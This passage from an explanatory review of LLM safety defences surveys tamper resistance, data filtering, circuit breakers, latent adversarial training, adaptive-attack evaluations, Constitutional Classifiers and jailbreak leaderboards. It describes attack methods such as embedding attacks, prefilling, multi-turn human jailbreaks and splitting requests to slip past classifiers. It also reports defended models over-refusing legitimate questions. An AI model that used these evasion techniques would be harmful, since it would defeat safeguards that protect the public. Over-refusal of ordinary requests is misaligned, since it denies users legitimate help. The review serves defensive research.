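SEAM hardly protected the model once its refusal direction was removed, which makes sense because the attack involves no gradients for SEAM to turn against the attacker. TAR did much better. The last column overstates the attack's success, because a request counts as broken if any of many variants worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues then added removal of the refusal direction to the training, which lowered the success rates of both attacks by 10% to 20%.

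### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and SEAM start from models that have already learned dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

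A program first searched every document for a list of technical terms. One version of the method discarded all documents with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. Another version, used for the last part of training, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and keep those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed in that part from 9.4% to 5.0%, so nearly half the flagged documents had apparently been harmless. Even a good classifier discards useful text if it can only accept or reject whole documents, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives as a reason to filter smaller pieces.

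The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less hazardous biology. A model can score 46% on this test without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. So the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the choices together.

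On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biological text they had filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid a rival method, Circuit Breakers, but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

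O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be a greater obstacle than computing time. The developers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over 200,000 dollars on them, and text with truly dangerous details would be harder to obtain.

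#### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit Breakers helped against this attack, so they complement filtering. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. This weakness matters most for agents that can search the web, although an attacker who can find the right document gains less from having a model read it.

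Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers' explanation is that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to comply or be abusive needs no particular facts and can arise from almost any text.

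*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) suggests that pretraining can make refusal more durable. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, models trained only on data rated safe lost many of their refusals, while a model whose training also included rephrased harmful text and special tags refused nearly as often as before. The test used only 50 harmful prompts, and removing the refusal direction is a milder attack than fine-tuning.

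#### Does ignorance slow relearning?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resist tampering. They argue that the same model can be represented by different sets of weights, and that these versions learn at different speeds.

Suppose that a model's output is the product of two weights. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6, so no test of the output could distinguish them. The gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the value of the other weight. If a training step adds a tenth of its gradient to each weight, the first pair becomes (2.3, 3.2), with a product of 7.36, and the second becomes (1.6, 6.1), with a product of 9.76. The second model's output has changed more than twice as much as the first's, although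 the two outputs were equal before the step.

The researchers rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a way that left their outputs unchanged and then trained them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
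| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance after allowing for this effect. The last row supports this conclusion, since an unfiltered model can be made to look as resistant as a filtered one without losing any knowledge. But the faster version of the filtered model caught up only on the questions it had trained on. It remained six points behind on new questions, which better measure recovered knowledge, though this gap is uncertain with three runs per model. The attack was also much shorter than the original study's 10,000 steps, and the exact theory covers only the simplest training algorithm.

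Their mathematical result is more certain. They construct a model that contains no information about the harmful task, yet learns it in a single step. So proving that a model lacks the knowledge cannot guarantee that it will relearn the task slowly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to slow relearning. They filter the training data and periodically interrupt pretraining with steps that make the unwanted text less likely. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Larger models had a better trade-off between this resistance and the loss of other abilities. However, if some of the resistance comes from the way the weights are written, an attacker might remove that part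 by rewriting them, so a convincing test would have to include such an attack.

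## How the defences hold up when others test them

Most of the defences described so far did well in tests by the people who built them. When outsiders have retested well-known defences, the results have usually been much worse. Many developers therefore no longer rely only on the model to refuse, and have added separate safeguards around it.

### Why developers' own tests look too good

Researchers typically test a defence by running known jailbreaks against the protected model and reporting how few succeed. Real attackers would look for new jailbreaks once these failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call for tests with adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and change their methods to defeat it. In their experience, defences whose only evidence is a near-zero attack success rate on public test sets are often among the easiest to break.

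Test sets are also small. Many of these studies use 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. If no attack succeeds on any of them, the true success rate could still be about 1.2%. A larger set of the same jailbreaks would narrow that range, but it wouldn't measure how well the defences handle other kinds.

Lenient judges, which mark harmful answers as safe, also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o check jailbreaks that human reviewers had already confirmed. It judged between 6% and 12% of them unsuccessful, depending on the defence.

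Finally, many tests allow only one attempt per request. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success and every request is equally easy to break, the chance of success rises to about 64% over 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If 2% of requests always succeed and the others never do, 50 attempts still break only 2%. A reported single-attempt rate of 2% is therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from 2% to 64% over 50 attempts, and developers need to measure repeated attempts to find the actual figure.

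### Two defences that act inside the model

Two defences from 2024 try to go deeper than refusal training by changing a model's internal activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that jailbreaks vary endlessly but must all make the model produce harmful text. They therefore trained models to disrupt the activations that would otherwise produce such text.

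Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If a is an activation in the original and a′ the corresponding one in the trained model, the two losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(a, a′))
harmless text: |a − a′|

The first loss falls to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The second loss keeps activations on harmless text unchanged. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

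In a model that already refuses, a harmful request would produce activations for refusing, not for writing harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers. The trained model often becomes incoherent partway through a harmful answer, rather than switching to a refusal as recovery training teaches.

The first results were impressive. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, and the average covers ten conditions, including plain requests:

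| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| PAIR rewording | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Optimised embeddings | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Average | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3, combined circuit breakers with other controls on its activations. It stopped every attack in the comparison except optimised embeddings, which succeeded 7.9% of the time.

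The other defence is latent adversarial training, from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It resembles continuous adversarial training, but adds the disturbance to the residual stream instead of the input embeddings. At each step, the software finds limited changes to four layers' activations that make a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to refuse despite them. Deeper layers represent a request more abstractly than its embeddings do, so the researchers hoped that one disturbance there would mimic the effect of many different jailbreaks.

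They combined the method with ordinary refusal training and disturbed embeddings. For Llama 3 8B, the success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR rewording | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 comparison does not include disturbed embeddings alone, so we cannot tell how much the deeper disturbances contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

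### What independent testers found

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack on both circuit-breaker models. The original search was sensitive to its settings, so its low success rate could have come from a weak search as easily as from a strong defence. Improving the search and its starting point raised success from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. Success reached 100% on both models only when they also generated 20 answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

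The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so the defence offered no measurable protection against someone who can choose the embeddings freely. But this attack requires the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how well circuit breakers work against text attacks.

Li and colleagues used experienced human jailbreakers to test four defences built on Llama 3 8B, including circuit breakers, Cygnet and latent adversarial training. Up to three people independently tried each of HarmBench's 240 requests, each spending at most 30 minutes on it. They could only chat with the models, but their conversations could be any length, whereas the automated attacks in most papers send a single message.

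The testers jailbroke Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every text attack. On the three defences with public weights, the testers succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. A successful jailbreak took 13.9 minutes on average against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training.

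People and programs worked under different conditions, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing their success rates too closely. More than 90% of the successful jailbreaks took several turns, so part of the gap may be due to longer conversations rather than human skill. But ordinary users can also hold long conversations, which makes testing with people more realistic.

The testers' comments also suggest a drawback that the benchmarks had missed. One tester said all the defended models were too safe to be worth using. Testers said the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish in response to certain terms, which blocked legitimate questions on the same subjects and made harmful requests more likely to succeed if they used other words. If they were right, a defence meant to act on harmful content still depended partly on vocabulary. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their harmless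 training data, so a low refusal rate on XSTest would not have revealed this problem.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations ran a much larger test in October 2025. They chose 12 published defences of four kinds: special instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers selected the automated attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people and checked successful attacks by hand.

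Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Against two defences based on instructions in the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. The best of the four filters let through 71% of attacks.

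Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they did not always need to know. Against a defence called MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded on every task.

The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much time or money that would take. The researchers also let the search for attacks on the filters use each filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally keep secret. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, so their failure does not show that every filter must fail. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is not evidence that a defence is robust.

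*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey of safety evaluations, also finds that every type of defence it covers still has weaknesses under adaptive testing. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the attacks that did succeed adapted to the models' answers.

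### Classifiers around the model

A determined attacker may eventually get past a model's refusal, so a provider can add a second system that does not depend on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's answer as it is written. The second can stop the answer at any point. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples for both classifiers. When the threat changes, the company can revise the list and generate new examples.

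The first version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes a structural weakness in it. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, so attackers could split up a harmful request or have the model give a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the question. Such tricks made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. But the gap between the two reduced scores suggests that a better trick might weaken the model less.

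The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a linear probe on the model's activations screens everything first. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

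The probe has to judge each answer while it is still incomplete, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that text too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give each position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / sum over all positions of exp(z)

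where z is the averaged score. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of 2 and −2, the first would receive 98% of the weight. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

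The combination works better than either part alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

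| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23% for the first, assuming the first adds as much as its original version did. Wrongful refusals are rare in all four systems, though slightly more common in the last than in the two before it.

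The improvement in robustness is less certain. The last rate comes from one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The rewards, the questions and the protected models also changed between some of the tests.

Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in such detail. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject area, in the version with two classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack required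 no access to the model's internals.

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave these classifiers out. The classifiers also cover only chosen subjects. A constitution about weapons does not cover fraud or harassment, and Anthropic publishes a list of the cybersecurity harms that the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model are not designed to prevent. A person blocked by one company's classifiers can also take the same request to a competitor.

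### How the frontier models of 2026 fare

That last possibility matters because protection varies so much between companies. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading systems for FAR.AI with their safeguards in place (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a set of 67, most of them public, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

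| System | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Progress can also be uneven within one company. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other areas.

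Universal jailbreaks may still exist despite the zeros. The test tried 1,000 random combinations out of more than 100 million, and finding none that worked is still compatible with about three in 1,000 working. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's responses. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the test a floor and not a certificate of safety.

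Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much more an adaptive attacker can find. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either, but CybersecAsia, a trade publication, reports that the UK institute had found one within hours of testing earlier in the year. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI's test. CybersecAsia also reports that Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The US government responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic restored it with an updated classifier that the company says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

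Attacks on the best-protected systems have nevertheless become much harder. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK institute compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes using a known attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. The institute has still jailbroken every model it has tested. Protection also depends on the subject. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

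Davies attributes the progress to effort and investment, not to models becoming more intelligent. Across the models his team compared, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, which fits the view that much of the protection comes from safeguards around a model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the improved robustness of GPT-5.6 mainly to the system around it, including classifiers that read the model's activations. GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while the complete system withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap suggests that the classifiers stopped many attacks that the model would have answered.

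These layers can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but that the model's classifiers would still block some harmless and borderline requests. The classifiers make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they intervene more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further tests of the model without its production safeguards. One used a fixed set of prompts. An attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training generated half of them, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. In the other test, attackers could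 adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests, and OpenAI also found that it refused fewer harmless requests. This is the best evidence so far that refusal within a frontier model can become more robust, though it comes from the developer's own tests. OpenAI still runs classifiers around Astra because 8.5% of the cyber jailbreak requests got past the model alone.
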